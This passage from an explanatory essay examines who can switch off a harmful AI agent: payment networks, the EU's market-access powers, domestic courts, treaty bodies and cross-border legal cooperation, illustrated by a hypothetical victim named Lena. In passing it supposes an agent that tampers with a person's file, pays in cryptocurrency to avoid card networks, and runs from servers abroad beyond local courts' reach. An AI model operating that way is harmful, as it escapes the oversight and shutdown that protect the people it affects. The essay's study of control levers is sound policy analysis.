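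Payment companies have forced changes that years of complaints had not. In December 2020 a newspaper column described videos of child abuse on Pornhub. Six days later Mastercard and Visa stopped handling the site's payments, and less than a week after that it had taken down most of its videos. But the card companies had also cut off WikiLeaks in 2010, after it published American diplomatic cables. No court had ordered either cutoff, and Iceland's supreme court did not rule until 2013 that Visa's local partner had to process donations to WikiLeaks again. An AI agent that pays in cryptocurrency may not need a card company.

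Restricting market access puts pressure only on companies that want to sell in that market. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw the model from the European market. Neither measure would remove copies that people had already downloaded. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download and run DeepSeek's open models.

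### Who holds the switches

Governments decide on exports and market access, while private companies run the servers and process the payments. Human rights bodies control almost none of this. The main exception is domestic courts, which can order a hosting company or a bank to act. A treaty body could only recommend that a state use its powers.

The law gives such a recommendation some weight. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that a state's duty to prevent genocide depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit it. Serbia had close ties to the Bosnian Serb forces and had not used them to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. Türk argues similarly in his letter that the few states hosting the leading AI companies have a "particular obligation" to make them act responsibly. By this reasoning, a government that could have had an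 agent's servers switched off and did nothing would be harder to excuse than one with no data centres. The judges in 2007 said that they were not setting a general rule for other treaties, so a human rights court would have to decide for itself to apply their reasoning.

Governments can also use such leverage against the people whom rights bodies protect. Since 2020, Türkiye has been able to ban advertising on large platforms that don't appoint a local representative, and then to slow their traffic until they are barely usable. Most of the big platforms appointed one. *The Illusion of Transparency and the Digital Obedience Regime*, by the Turkish rights group İFÖD, calls what followed "minimal viable compliance" and says that nearly every platform fails to publish the figures on takedown requests that the same law requires. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Tech giants help Ankara censor online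 speech on a massive scale* reports that the platforms carry out large numbers of the government's requests to remove posts and hand over users' data. The threat of losing the market clearly changed the companies' behaviour, but mostly in ways the government cared about.

A rights body should therefore want a judge to approve any order to cut off an agent, quickly and, if necessary, after the cutoff. It should also want people to have a way to object if the order shuts down the wrong server, since a hospital might be using the same machine.

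For Lena, distance would be the worst obstacle. If investigators traced the agent to a rented server in another country, her own courts couldn't order the host to do anything unless it also did business in her country, so her government would have to ask the other country's government for help. In 2013 a US presidential review group found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests for evidence. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime run 24-hour contact points and can ask each other to preserve computer data immediately. That could save the record of what the agent did to Lena's file, but it would not oblige anyone to switch the agent off.
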